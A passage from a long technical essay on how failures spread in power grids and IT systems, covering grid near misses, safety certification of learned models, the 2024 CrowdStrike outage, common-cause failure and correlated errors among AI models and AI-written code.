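Ten escapes in a row are therefore too few to distinguish a very safe grid from a fairly dangerous one. If each event had a 26% chance of ending in collapse, a grid would still come through all ten about one time in 20. The 26% figure is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the same record is compatible with a chance of zero.

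The difference matters over a few decades. If a dangerous event happens every two years, a 26% chance of collapse means about one collapse every eight years, while a 1% chance means one every 200 years. An operator with ten escapes in 20 years could face either rate. The escapes also show that the grid often reaches a dangerous state, which is less of a concern for an operator with few near misses.

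Real events don't fit the calculation perfectly. The three Virginia events involved the same area and the same kind of equipment, so they provide less information than three independent events would. Grids also change, and a narrow escape in 2006 is weak evidence about a grid that has since replaced many of its conventional power stations with wind and solar farms.

A more serious problem is how people choose the events to count. A near miss is by definition an event that did not end in the larger failure, so a list of near misses will always have a perfect record. The fair comparison includes every event that reached the same dangerous point, whatever happened next. For separations of the continental European grid, the list since 2003 has at least five entries:

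- **September 2003:** Italy separated and had an almost complete blackout, according to AEEG's *Report on the Events of September 28th, 2003* (2004), from the Italian energy regulator.
- **November 2006:** the grid split into three, and load shedding prevented a collapse.
- **January 2021:** the grid split into two, and few customers lost power.
- **July 2021:** Spain and Portugal separated for about an hour, and some customers lost power, according to ACER's *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022).
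- **April 2025:** Spain and Portugal separated and collapsed.

A separated area blacked out in two of the five cases. Five cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and in 2025 the collapse was already under way when the lines to France opened. But the three escapes alone would suggest that separated areas always survive. Supporters of the bounded view can reply that the rest of the continent kept running all five times. This is true and important, although by the same formula five successes still allow a 45% chance of a continent-wide collapse per separation.

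### Telling skill from luck

How much of the safety margin each near miss used is more informative than the number of near misses. Suppose two grids have each survived ten dangerous events, which used between 20% and 30% of the margin on the first grid and between 10% and 95% on the second. The first grid's design probably stopped its failures, but an event slightly worse than those on record could collapse the second. The European figures, from 10% to 93%, look more like the second grid's, though they come from only two events and the 93% is from 2006.

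Engineers can learn even more from a single event by simulating what would have happened if one more component had failed or the staff had acted five minutes later. Bernabeu and colleagues did this for the 2016 PJM incident and estimated how much the control room's intervention reduced the risk, which the system's survival alone does not show.

It also matters whether whatever stopped the failure was meant to do so. France and Italy had arranged in advance to disconnect industrial customers, and the equipment did so at the planned frequency. The wind farms that helped stop the failure in north-eastern Europe in 2006 were much closer to luck, since they made matters worse again within minutes. Texas falls somewhere between the two, because manual load shedding is a planned defence carried out by trained staff, but nobody had planned for it to work within nine minutes while plants kept failing.

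The same causes have recurred, which suggests that the escapes have not led to better protection. Small power plants on local networks disconnected too readily in 2006, and UCTE recommended that they meet the same requirements as large ones. After the separation of July 2021, ACER again said it was essential to avoid such disconnections. Some small plants also disconnected early in the Iberian collapse. A grid that survives the same fault several times may have a strong second line of defence, but it is relying on that defence more often than its designers intended.

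Surviving repeated events like these is reassuring only if the events stay about the same size. Two losses of 1,500 MW in Virginia were weak evidence of how the grid would handle a loss of 3,800 MW. Surviving that loss is likewise limited evidence about a larger one, and the two main clusters of data centres in northern Virginia have a combined maximum demand of about 6,400 MW.

Engineers can also check whether each wave of disconnections is smaller than the one before. In July 2026 the second wave was 37% as large as the first, so the disconnections were dying out even though voltage was still rising. If a larger first wave raised the voltage enough to push that ratio above 100%, each wave would be bigger than the last until no data centres were left to disconnect or power stations began to disconnect as well.

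## Do slow equipment replacement and safety certification delay AI control?

Most of the relays, transformers and generators involved in these near misses will still be in service in the 2030s. Supporters of the bounded view argue that AI cannot quickly take over critical control, because the equipment lasts for decades and safety-critical software needs an approval that today's AI models cannot get. If they are right, existing protections will stay in place for years, which would support the fifth premise.

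### How long equipment lasts

The service lives below are rough planning figures, and much equipment outlasts them.

| Equipment | Typical service life | Related systems that companies replace sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | 40 years or more | Temperature and oil monitors |
| Protective relays | 15 to 20 years if digital, 40 or more if electromechanical | Software that calculates and stores their settings |
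| Plant control systems | 15 to 25 years | Control-room computers and displays |
| Railway signalling | 25 to 40 years | Timetabling and traffic management software |
| Airliners | 20 to 30 years | Flight-planning software and crew tablets |

The US Department of Energy estimated in 2012 that the country's large transformers were about 40 years old on average. New York's subway still uses some signals from the 1930s. San Francisco's light-rail system has run since 1998 on train control software that staff load from floppy disks.

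These lifetimes slow change less than they seem to. If relays last 20 years and their ages are evenly spread, companies replace half of them within ten years. Growth also adds new equipment. If the number of devices on a grid grows by 5% a year, 39% of them will be less than ten years old a decade from now, even if companies retire none of the old ones. The systems in the right-hand column of the table matter more, because they influence long-lived equipment and companies can replace them at any time.

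### What certification requires

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for electronic safety systems. It defines four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), each with a limit on how often a safety function may fail. Some functions work continuously, while others act only in an emergency, such as shutting off gas when the pressure gets too high.

| Level | Emergency function: failures when needed | Continuous function: dangerous failures |
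|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Under 1 in 10 | Under 1 in 100,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | Under 1 in 100 | Under 1 in 1 million hours |
| SIL 3 | Under 1 in 1,000 | Under 1 in 10 million hours |
| SIL 4 | Under 1 in 10,000 | Under 1 in 100 million hours |

Engineers choose the safety integrity level (SIL) by working backwards from the risk the owner will accept. If the pressure in a tank becomes dangerous once in 10 years, and the owner will accept an explosion no more than once in 20,000 years, the shut-off may fail at most once in 2,000 emergencies. That requires SIL 3.

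The limits apply to the whole function, including sensors and valves. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from records of similar valves, but software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, and nobody has a list of those mistakes. The standard therefore requires developers to use methods such as written requirements, coding rules, reviews and independent assessment, which become stricter at higher levels. The 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

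A nuclear reactor protection system has several independent channels, but if they all run the same program, one mistake can disable them all. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires owners to analyse this risk, known as common-cause failure, and, where necessary, to provide a backup that works differently. The owner of the Oconee plant in South Carolina applied in 2008 to install a digital protection system. The Commission approved it in 2010, and the first reactor received it in 2011.

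DO-178C is the main software standard for aircraft. It has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could cause a crash, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives. Developers must trace every requirement to the code that carries it out, show that no code exists without a requirement, and test every condition in every decision the program makes. Regulators separately require that a failure able to destroy the aircraft happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

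### Why learned models fit these rules badly

A *learned model* is a program that a computer has derived from examples, and most current AI is of this kind. Certification assumes that someone can write down what a program should do in every situation. A programmer can specify that a relay must open above 1,800 amperes, but nobody can write a similar rule for recognizing a runway in a camera image, so engineers use a learned model for that task.

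*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, explains that people cannot directly understand a model's design or trace its details to its intended functions. A reviewer can ask which requirement a line of ordinary code serves, but the millions of numbers inside a model have no such individual purpose.

Testing cannot fully make up for this. By the same 95% confidence calculation as for near misses, a system that has run for T hours without failing could still have a failure rate of up to about 3/T per hour. Showing that the rate is below one failure per billion hours would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Ordinary software has the same problem, but its reviewers can also rely on a design they can read.

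Testing can show whether a system meets less demanding targets. Showing that an emergency function meets SIL 3 would take about 3,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, which a computer might run in a day. The result would be valid only if the simulated emergencies resembled the real ones. Spain's load shedding, for example, would have passed any number of tests that simulated only falling frequency.

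Updates also make certification difficult. When programmers correct ordinary software, they can often show which parts the change affects and retest those. Retraining a model can change its response to any input, so the earlier tests no longer prove much. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting and may get worse, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. Even a fixed model can become less accurate as the grid changes, and its owner then has to either keep using the outdated model or seek approval for an updated one.

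One way around these problems is to certify a simple limiter instead of the model. The model proposes an action, and a conventional program blocks it if it would exceed a fixed limit. Google has let AI control the cooling of some data centres since 2018 in roughly this way, with a local control system checking each instruction. A limiter works well when safety depends on a few numbers, such as a maximum temperature. The approach is harder to use on a power grid, where the same switching action can be safe at noon and dangerous an hour later.

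### Where regulators stood in 2025 and 2026

Aviation regulators have the most detailed position. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said in March 2024 guidance that it would initially accept no learned models in airborne functions at levels A or B. It would accept models that find patterns without labelled examples only at level D. It plans to revisit these limits as it gains experience.

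The draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE has a similar limit. Its first edition covers only models that are trained on labelled examples and stay fixed in use, and only up to level C. For air traffic software, it is one level more permissive than EASA's 2024 guidance. The committee began work in 2019, and its first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. It had hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

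EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that a second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale that certified systems may not learn during operation and that updates must go through a documented change process (*Navigating the Runway*). In the same article, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for AI that makes its own decisions, even under human oversight.

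These limits are likely to loosen. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed guidance on systems that learn by trial and error and on operations where the human user may be absent. AI could also speed up certification. Ryan reports that one of the ten finalists in a September 2026 EASA competition was a tool that helps engineers with certification work. Certification is therefore more likely to delay AI control than to block it permanently.

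Outside aviation, the most relevant document is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all. *Operational technology* means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies write that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings. They advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control.

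The agencies also warn that AI may not meet the safety standards of critical infrastructure, and that existing technical standards for AI mostly cover office and business systems. They mention a higher risk of cascading failure where AI couples actions more tightly, a concern close to Perrow's. But companies are not required to follow the guidance.

The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in electricity, gas, water or critical digital infrastructure. High-risk systems will face binding requirements for testing, records and human oversight. The Act will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's summary, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). A tool that only forecasts demand probably does not count as a safety component, even if staff rely on it to decide how much reserve to hold.

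### How AI enters around certified equipment

Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, describe how AI reaches electric utilities in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*. Large utilities can build AI tools themselves, while smaller ones usually buy products that already contain AI. AI also comes inside devices such as smart meters. Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the electric sector and do not expect standards to keep pace with adoption. They think smaller utilities may adopt AI quickly, partly because they face less regulation.

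None of the uses below requires a company to replace a certified device.

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, already uses machine learning to forecast how much charge batteries will hold and how much power large flexible users will draw, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). Such forecasts affect which power stations its staff start in advance. If a demand forecast for a cold evening is 2,500 MW too low, the error exceeds the 2,300 MW of fast reserves that ERCOT tries to hold, even if no equipment has failed.

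ERCOT also proposes tools that would recommend actions to its control-room operators in real time. EPRI (2026) offers a trial version of a language-model tool that sorts control-room alarms by urgency and answers questions about them. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* describes another, which a US national laboratory is developing to run on the grid operator's own computers. In aviation, another finalist in the EASA competition was a cockpit system that helps crews compare options, though its developer emphasizes that the pilot still decides. Such tools can affect what happens to a breaker or a rudder without having authority over it.

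**Maintenance scheduling.** CISA and its partners give a hypothetical example of an AI system that warns of generator failures 30 days ahead and is meant to reduce downtime by 25%. The only risk they list is that the company might replace parts too early. Missing a failure is worse for reliability. If the system reports that a failing generator is healthy and the company postpones an inspection, the generator may break down when the grid most needs it.

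Certification is a much stronger barrier to a learned model that runs inside the equipment than to readable code that a model wrote beforehand. Engineers use software to design networks, calculate relay settings and program controllers, and AI can do part of this work. It can also write the uncertified programs that pass data between a company's systems, such as a script that copies line ratings into the control-room software. Even certified software can contain AI-written code. Under the aviation rules, a tool that writes code needs no approval of its own if developers check its output as thoroughly as they would a programmer's.

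According to CISA and its partners, some modern industrial controllers already run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads. Suppliers are adding more, including models that predict grid frequency. The agencies advise buyers to insist that suppliers tell them which products contain AI and let them switch it off. This advice suggests some companies may have AI in their equipment without knowing it.

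### An unchanged relay with settings from an AI tool

Manufacturers test each type of grid relay against international standards, and grid companies approve a model before they install it. This process is less demanding than certification under IEC 61508, but it also makes the relay's internal logic slow to change. It doesn't slow changes to the relay's settings, because engineers enter those separately for each line.

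Suppose two parallel 230 kV lines each carry 500 amperes (A), or about 200 MW. Each line can carry 1,000 A, so either could take over the whole flow if the other failed. A relay on each line opens the circuit breakers when the current exceeds its setting. The setting has to be lower than the smallest current a short circuit would cause, here 2,500 A, but high enough for the line to carry extra power in an emergency. A common criterion in NERC's standards is 150% of the line's rating, which is 1,500 A. An engineer might choose 1,800 A.

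The company now buys an AI tool that reads its equipment records and calculates settings for the whole network. The tool finds an old record from before these lines were rebuilt some years ago, when they were rated at only 600 A. It applies the 150% criterion correctly, but to the outdated rating, and sets both relays to 900 A.

For months nothing happens, because 500 A is well below the 900 A relay setting. Then a storm brings down one line. The other could safely carry the resulting 1,000 A for as long as necessary, but its relay disconnects it. The area loses 400 MW of supply after a single fault, although its grid appeared to comply with the N-1 rule. The control-room software gave no warning because it compared the flow with the line's rating, not the relay's setting.

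The relay worked as its manufacturer had tested it. People made similar mistakes with relay settings, without AI, before the 1965 blackout and the 2006 split of the European grid.

AI changes how such mistakes are distributed. A relay can also be set too high to detect a real short circuit, so lines usually have a backup relay. If engineers set 2% of relays too high and their mistakes are independent, both relays are wrong on 0.04% of lines. If the AI tool makes half as many mistakes but always repeats them on the backup, both relays are wrong on 1% of lines, 25 times as many.

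Engineers' mistakes are not fully independent either, since the same person often sets both relays. The comparison also leaves out how AI could improve settings. A tool that checked every setting against the rules might have found the wrong ones at Iberian power plants before April 2025.

A separate check would catch the error in the example only if it used separate data. A program that read the same old record would accept 900 A as correct. For aviation, EASA (2026) proposes in a conference paper that a tool may need no approval if someone fully and independently verifies its results. If people rely on the results without such a check, EASA proposes that the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk. NERC requires companies to review new relay settings, however they calculated them, but it has no comparable test for the tool that calculates them.

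### What slowness costs

Slow replacement also leaves known faults in place. In March 2025 a transformer fire at the North Hyde substation in west London closed Heathrow Airport for most of a day. NESO's investigation found that moisture had probably entered one of the transformer's insulated connections. Oil samples had shown raised moisture there in 2018, almost seven years earlier.

Certification can have a similar effect on software, because every correction needs approval. In 2015 the FAA warned that the generators on a Boeing 787 could all shut down if their control units ran continuously for 248 days, because a counter in the software would overflow. The FAA ordered airlines to switch the power off and on regularly until Boeing had a correction ready. That protected passengers but made safety depend on airlines remembering a routine task.

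Damaged equipment can also be hard to replace. The US National Infrastructure Advisory Council reported in 2024 that large transformers took 80 to 210 weeks to arrive. Suppose a substation has two transformers, either of which could supply the area alone, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a year. If one fails and a replacement takes a month, the chance that the other fails in the meantime is less than 0.1%. If the replacement takes three years, it is about 3%. A long delivery time can therefore remove much of the benefit of having a spare.

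The slow equipment replacement and certification that delay AI control also delay better conventional protection. For example, automatic switching of shunt reactors, which doesn't require AI, might have prevented the Iberian blackout.

### Which functions certification covers

| Function | Does certification keep learned models out? |
|---|---|
| Reactor shutdown, aircraft flight controls, railway interlocking | Yes, for now |
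| Emergency shutdown of industrial plants | Mostly, and more firmly at higher safety levels |
| Internal logic of grid relays | Partly, through type tests and buyers' approval |
| Relay settings | No, although rules apply to the result |
| Demand forecasts, dispatch and maintenance planning | No |
| Cloud configuration and traffic management | No |

*Interlocking* is the part of railway signalling that prevents two trains from receiving conflicting routes. The argument from certification is strong for interlocking and the other functions in the first row because they have clear specifications and a regulator can refuse permission to operate without them.

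This argument is much weaker for the cascades that black out regions or disable cloud services. AWS and Microsoft needed no safety certificate for the automation that failed in 2025 and 2026, and cloud companies replace their servers every few years. On power grids, control-room staff keep disturbances small mainly by using forecasts, network models and dispatch software, none of which has an equivalent of level A.

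Certified safety functions can make a blackout larger, as relays do when they disconnect healthy power stations. A reactor that shuts down correctly is safe, but its shutdown removes about 1,000 MW from the grid.

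## Does old and varied equipment limit how far failures spread?

Infrastructure is replaced slowly, so most of it is a mixture of old and new equipment from many makers. Supporters of the bounded view say this mixture offers protection, because a fault in one product cannot disable a different one. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024 seems to support them, since it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers but no Macs.

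### Diversity, separation and manual fallback

People who make this argument often treat three different protections as one. *Diversity* means that parts doing the same job have different designs, such as two relays from different manufacturers. *Separation* means that parts have no connection through which a fault could spread. *Manual fallback* means that staff can do the work by an older method when the equipment fails.

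A system can have one of these without the others. Two identical computers with no network connection are separate but not diverse, so a date that their software can't handle will crash both at the same moment. A Windows server and a Linux server that depend on the same database are diverse but not separate.

Manual fallback can work when other safeguards have failed. In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored supply within about six hours.

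Manual methods are usually much slower, though. During the CrowdStrike outage, some airline staff in India wrote boarding passes by hand. If an airport normally checks in 600 passengers an hour and its staff can handle 150 by hand, 1,800 people will be waiting after four hours.

### What the CrowdStrike file did

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of attack, and the company regularly sends it small files that describe new attack methods. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a type of rule with 21 fields, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

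For months the missing 21st value did no harm, because every rule had a *wildcard*, an entry that matches anything, in the 21st field, so the program never tried to read the value. CrowdStrike's tests used wildcards there too. On 19 July the company released a rule that required a specific value in that field. Its checking software was written for a program that supplied 21 values, so it approved the file. On customers' computers, the program tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, and Windows crashed.

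Part of Falcon runs in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, where an error can stop the whole computer instead of one program. It also loads early when a computer starts, to catch malicious software that also loads early. Many computers therefore crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download a correction.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that did not repair computers that had already crashed. Someone had to start each one in safe mode, a minimal version of Windows, and delete the file, as GeekWire describes. Computers with encrypted disks also needed a recovery key, and some companies had stored their keys on servers that had crashed too. At 15 minutes per computer, 50 technicians would need more than six working days to repair 10,000 computers. About 99% of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online by 29 July.

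Linux and macOS computers kept running because Falcon does not use this file on them, according to CrowdStrike. Falcon had crashed some Linux computers earlier that year for unrelated reasons. A company with both Windows and Linux computers could therefore have had crashes on two occasions, but not on all its computers at once.

Most Windows computers were safe as well. Microsoft put the share affected at less than 1%, so the variety of security products had already limited the failure. But the share of computers that run a product is a poor guide to how much damage its failure can do. CrowdStrike's customers included many large organizations that other people depend on, and Bennett School (2024) lists banks, airports, hospitals and emergency services among those disrupted.

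CrowdStrike then corrected the number of values, made the program check the length of the list before reading from it, and began testing every field with specific values. It also began releasing these files in stages and let customers choose when to receive them. Staging provides some of the benefit of diversity without a second product, because customers' computers no longer all change at once. However, some computers receive protection against a new attack later.

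### Did outdated software save anyone?

The popular story that Southwest Airlines escaped the outage because it still used Windows 3.1, which dates from 1992, began with a social media post whose author later admitted to trolling, according to OSnews. Later versions relied on a newspaper article about the airline's scheduling failure of December 2022, which quoted someone saying that some of its systems "look historic like they were designed on Windows 95". That remark is about the systems' appearance and doesn't show which operating system they ran on.

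OSnews did not prove that Southwest has no such computers, but they aren't needed to explain why the airline was unaffected. Any Windows computer without Falcon was safe, however new. Alaska Airlines said that it was unaffected too, Fortune (2024) reported on the day. Alaska had its own outage in July 2025, which it blamed on a hardware failure at a data centre (Michigan Public, 2025).

Old technology has done Southwest more harm than good. Rogelberg (2024), in *The CrowdStrike outage had an outsized impact on Delta, analysts say*, reports that outdated technology delayed Southwest's recovery from its 2022 failure, in which the airline cancelled almost 17,000 flights, more than twice as many as Delta did in 2024.

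The argument that different systems gave protection from the 2024 global IT outage is stronger for China and Russia. A Gartner analyst said the outage had almost no effect on public life in China, according to NBC Chicago's *Here's why China was largely unaffected by Friday's IT outage* (2024). Russian officials said their country was spared because sanctions had forced it to become self-sufficient, although some experts thought its systems could still be vulnerable (Reuters' *Sanctioned Russia emerges unscathed in global IT outage* (2024)).

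A country can use different products from the rest of the world and still have little variety among its own systems. The co-founder of the Chinese security company 360 claimed that 90% of China's computers run its antivirus software, according to The Straits Times' *Tech Outage Leaves China Unscathed Showcasing Drive for Self-Sufficiency* (2024). He has a reason to give a high figure, but if it is even roughly right, a bad update from 360 could crash a much larger share of computers in China than CrowdStrike's update crashed worldwide.

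### How a shared cause changes the odds

If two components each fail with probability 0.001 on a given day, and do so independently, both fail on the same day with probability 0.000001. Engineers often allow for common-cause failure with a *beta factor*, the share of each component's failures that come from a cause affecting both:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

where:

- p is the probability that one component fails;
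- β is the beta factor.

If β is 5%, the result is 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about 0.000051. That is about fifty times the figure for independent failures, even though 95% of failures still have separate causes.

Adding a third component of the same kind hardly helps. Three independent components would fail together with probability one in a billion, but the shared cause disables all three and keeps the probability near 0.00005. Reducing β to 1% helps much more, lowering the probability that two components fail together to about 0.000011, which is the argument for buying a different design instead of another copy.

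The different design may be less reliable, however. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that allows for this:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two components' failure probabilities, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. With both probabilities at 0.001 and ρ at 0.05, the probability that both fail is again about 0.000051. Suppose the company replaces one component with a different design that lowers ρ to 0.02 but fails four times as often. The probability that both fail falls by only 14%, to 0.000044.

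Diversity can also limit how many organizations fail at once. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same security product, which has a 1% chance each year of an update that disables its users' computers. All 100 hospitals lose their computers about once a century. If 25 hospitals use each of four products with the same risk, 25 hospitals lose their computers about once every 25 years, and all 100 almost never lose them at once. The average number of hospital outages per year is the same, but the smaller failures do less harm in total because ambulances can take patients to another hospital when only a quarter are down.

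### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Using different software helps only if the versions fail at different times. In *N-version programming*, separate teams each write a version of a program from the same specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the answer that most of them give.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked alone, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

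Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Programmers at different universities made the same mistakes. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

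The researchers also cautioned that students had written the programs, that none was longer than about 1,000 lines, and that other problems might produce less overlap in failures. They concluded only that using several versions may be less reliable than predicted by assuming the versions fail independently, not that it is useless.

### The 2003 debate on software monoculture

In the summer of 2003, worms such as Blaster spread through Windows computers around the world. That September, seven security specialists, including Dan Geer and Bruce Schneier, published *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*. They argued that Microsoft's dominance had created a monoculture, as when a region plants a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. Among other measures, they proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry.

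The paper was controversial partly because a trade group that included Microsoft's competitors had published it. Geer's employer, which had Microsoft as a client, dismissed him. Critics replied that a company with several operating systems has to secure and update all of them, and that an attacker who needs only one way in has more options.

The critics' point is strongest for theft, where one weak computer can be enough, and matters less for outages. If half of a hospital's computers had run Linux or macOS in July 2024, the CrowdStrike file could not have crashed that half. But the hospital would have benefited only if those computers could do the work of the others. For example, a hospital that keeps its patient records on Windows and its payroll on Linux meets the proposed limit but has no backup for either.

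### When variety causes failures

Variety makes a system less reliable if every part has to work. Suppose an airline needs four programs to fly, for bookings, crews, baggage and maintenance. It buys them from four suppliers, and each program has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year, independent of the others. The chance that at least one fails is 3.9%. With a single supplier whose programs always fail together, it would be 1%.

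Airlines have this problem because they can buy few ready-made programs for their work and have to build their own or combine those of several suppliers. Eash Sundaram, formerly JetBlue's chief information officer, told Michigan Public that a failure in one of these systems spreads quickly. He estimated that 100 cancelled flights can shut down an airline's whole network.

Mixed systems are also harder to understand. Staff need to know how each product behaves and how it affects the others, and fewer of them will know any one product well. The parts can follow different rules, as with the mismatched relay limits before the 2006 split of the European grid and Spain's higher voltage limit before the 2025 blackout.

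Old equipment often provides less information. A digital relay can record the current and voltage during a fault, while an electromechanical one usually shows only that it operated. An old device may also fail unnoticed because it can't report its own condition. But an electromechanical relay has no software for a bad update to break, so keeping some of both types protects a grid better against bad updates, though it makes ordinary faults harder for operators to find.

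### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Operating companies could use AI from different suppliers in the hope that one system will catch another's errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

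Later results support the same conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but voting could not identify which one.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for people. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old. Newer models are not necessarily more varied, since Kim and colleagues found more agreement among better models.

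Pairing models from different families reduces shared errors only a little. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether statements were true. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. By their formula, if each model is wrong 1% of the time, both are wrong 0.37% of the time when they share a family and 0.27% when they don't, compared with 0.01% if their errors were independent. The measured benefit was smaller. With one method of reading the models' judgements, both models accepted 8.9% of false statements when they came from different families and 9.8% when they came from the same one. With another method, pairs from different families did slightly worse.

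Even these correlations can understate the risk for a large group of models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 67 models and found that, on open-ended problems, every model failed at once 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as estimated from pairs of models.

None of these experiments involved running a grid or cloud service, where a model would have live measurements to work from. They are still a good reason not to treat a second AI model as an independent check on the first.

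### Do coding assistants make software more alike?

AI could also reduce variety indirectly, through the programs it helps people write. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) attributes half of the AI-made changes it counted from December 2025 to April 2026 to one tool, Anthropic's Claude Code. The true share may differ, because the paper's method can count only tools that leave a trace in a project's history.

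AI coding assistants also favour Python, choosing it for 58% of tasks where speed mattered and another language might have been better, according to research cited in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025). Programmers have reason to accept such choices. Zhang, Jiang and Ma (2025) found in *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* that the quality of AI-written code differed by up to 84% between libraries that do similar jobs. A team that relies on AI will tend to pick the library that AI handles well. If most teams pick the same library, a fault in it will reach more of them.

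*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) analysed 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 online contests since 2019. After ChatGPT appeared, the programs became more alike in wording but not in method. The clearest change was in the *random seed*, an arbitrary number that makes a random calculation repeatable. By May 2026, 92% of the programs that set a seed used 42, a number from a joke in a comic novel and already popular with programmers.

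Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?*, found no consistent increase in code similarity in 50 long-running open-source projects, and similarity fell in the Java projects. But they compared pieces of code within each project, so their result does not show whether different companies' software is becoming more alike.

Burtch's explanation is that people still choose the main method themselves and leave minor details to the assistant. These details can matter a great deal in an outage. Suppose 10,000 programs lose contact with a service at the same moment, and all retry exactly five seconds later because assistants suggested that delay. The service receives 10,000 requests at once, which may make it fail again. If the delays were spread evenly over ten seconds, it would receive about 1,000 a second. No one has shown that assistants have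 caused an outage this way, but retry delays are the sort of choice that Burtch found becoming more alike.

### Can cheaper software restore variety?

AI may also increase variety by making custom software affordable. A small utility that once had to buy the same scheduling program as its neighbours could have its own written. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) estimates that annual growth in new packages on PyPI, the main public collection of Python code, rose by about 20 percentage points after coding agents arrived in early 2025. But many of these packages may depend on the same few older ones, so the growth may not make software more independent.

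Cheap programming also gives companies less reason to keep old systems. In 2024 the US defence research agency DARPA started a programme to automate the translation of old C code into Rust, a language that guards against errors like the one in CrowdStrike's software, which read past the end of a list. Translation could make each program safer but also make programs more alike. If many companies use the same AI tool and it mistranslates an instruction that their old programs share, their translated programs will all have the same new fault.

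In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment to test how independent AI-written programs are. They gave the original specification to coding agents from five suppliers, which ran 23 models and wrote in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those 48 programs made no mistakes in a million cases.

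Two or more of the other programs still failed together in 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. This ratio is lower than in the original experiment, but that does not show that AI programs are more varied than students' programs, because a single bad program with 10,469 failures raised the number of coincidences expected by chance. Among programs written in the same language, shared failures were 17 to 155 times more common than expected under independence.

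The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different suppliers made this mistake in all three languages.

Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of the gain came from outvoting the one bad program; the others averaged about 173 failures each. The worst groups of three failed 419 times because at least two of their programs shared a mistake.

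Cost is no longer a strong reason to run only one version. But a company that wants real diversity has to test whether its versions fail on the same inputs, because using different suppliers, models and programming languages did not guarantee diversity here.

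## Which protections need people in the control room?

Two AI models can make the same mistake, so operating companies still rely on people to catch some of what their automatic systems miss. How much a protection depends on people depends mostly on how fast it has to act.

| Time available | Protections | What people do | What AI could take over |
|---|---|---|---|
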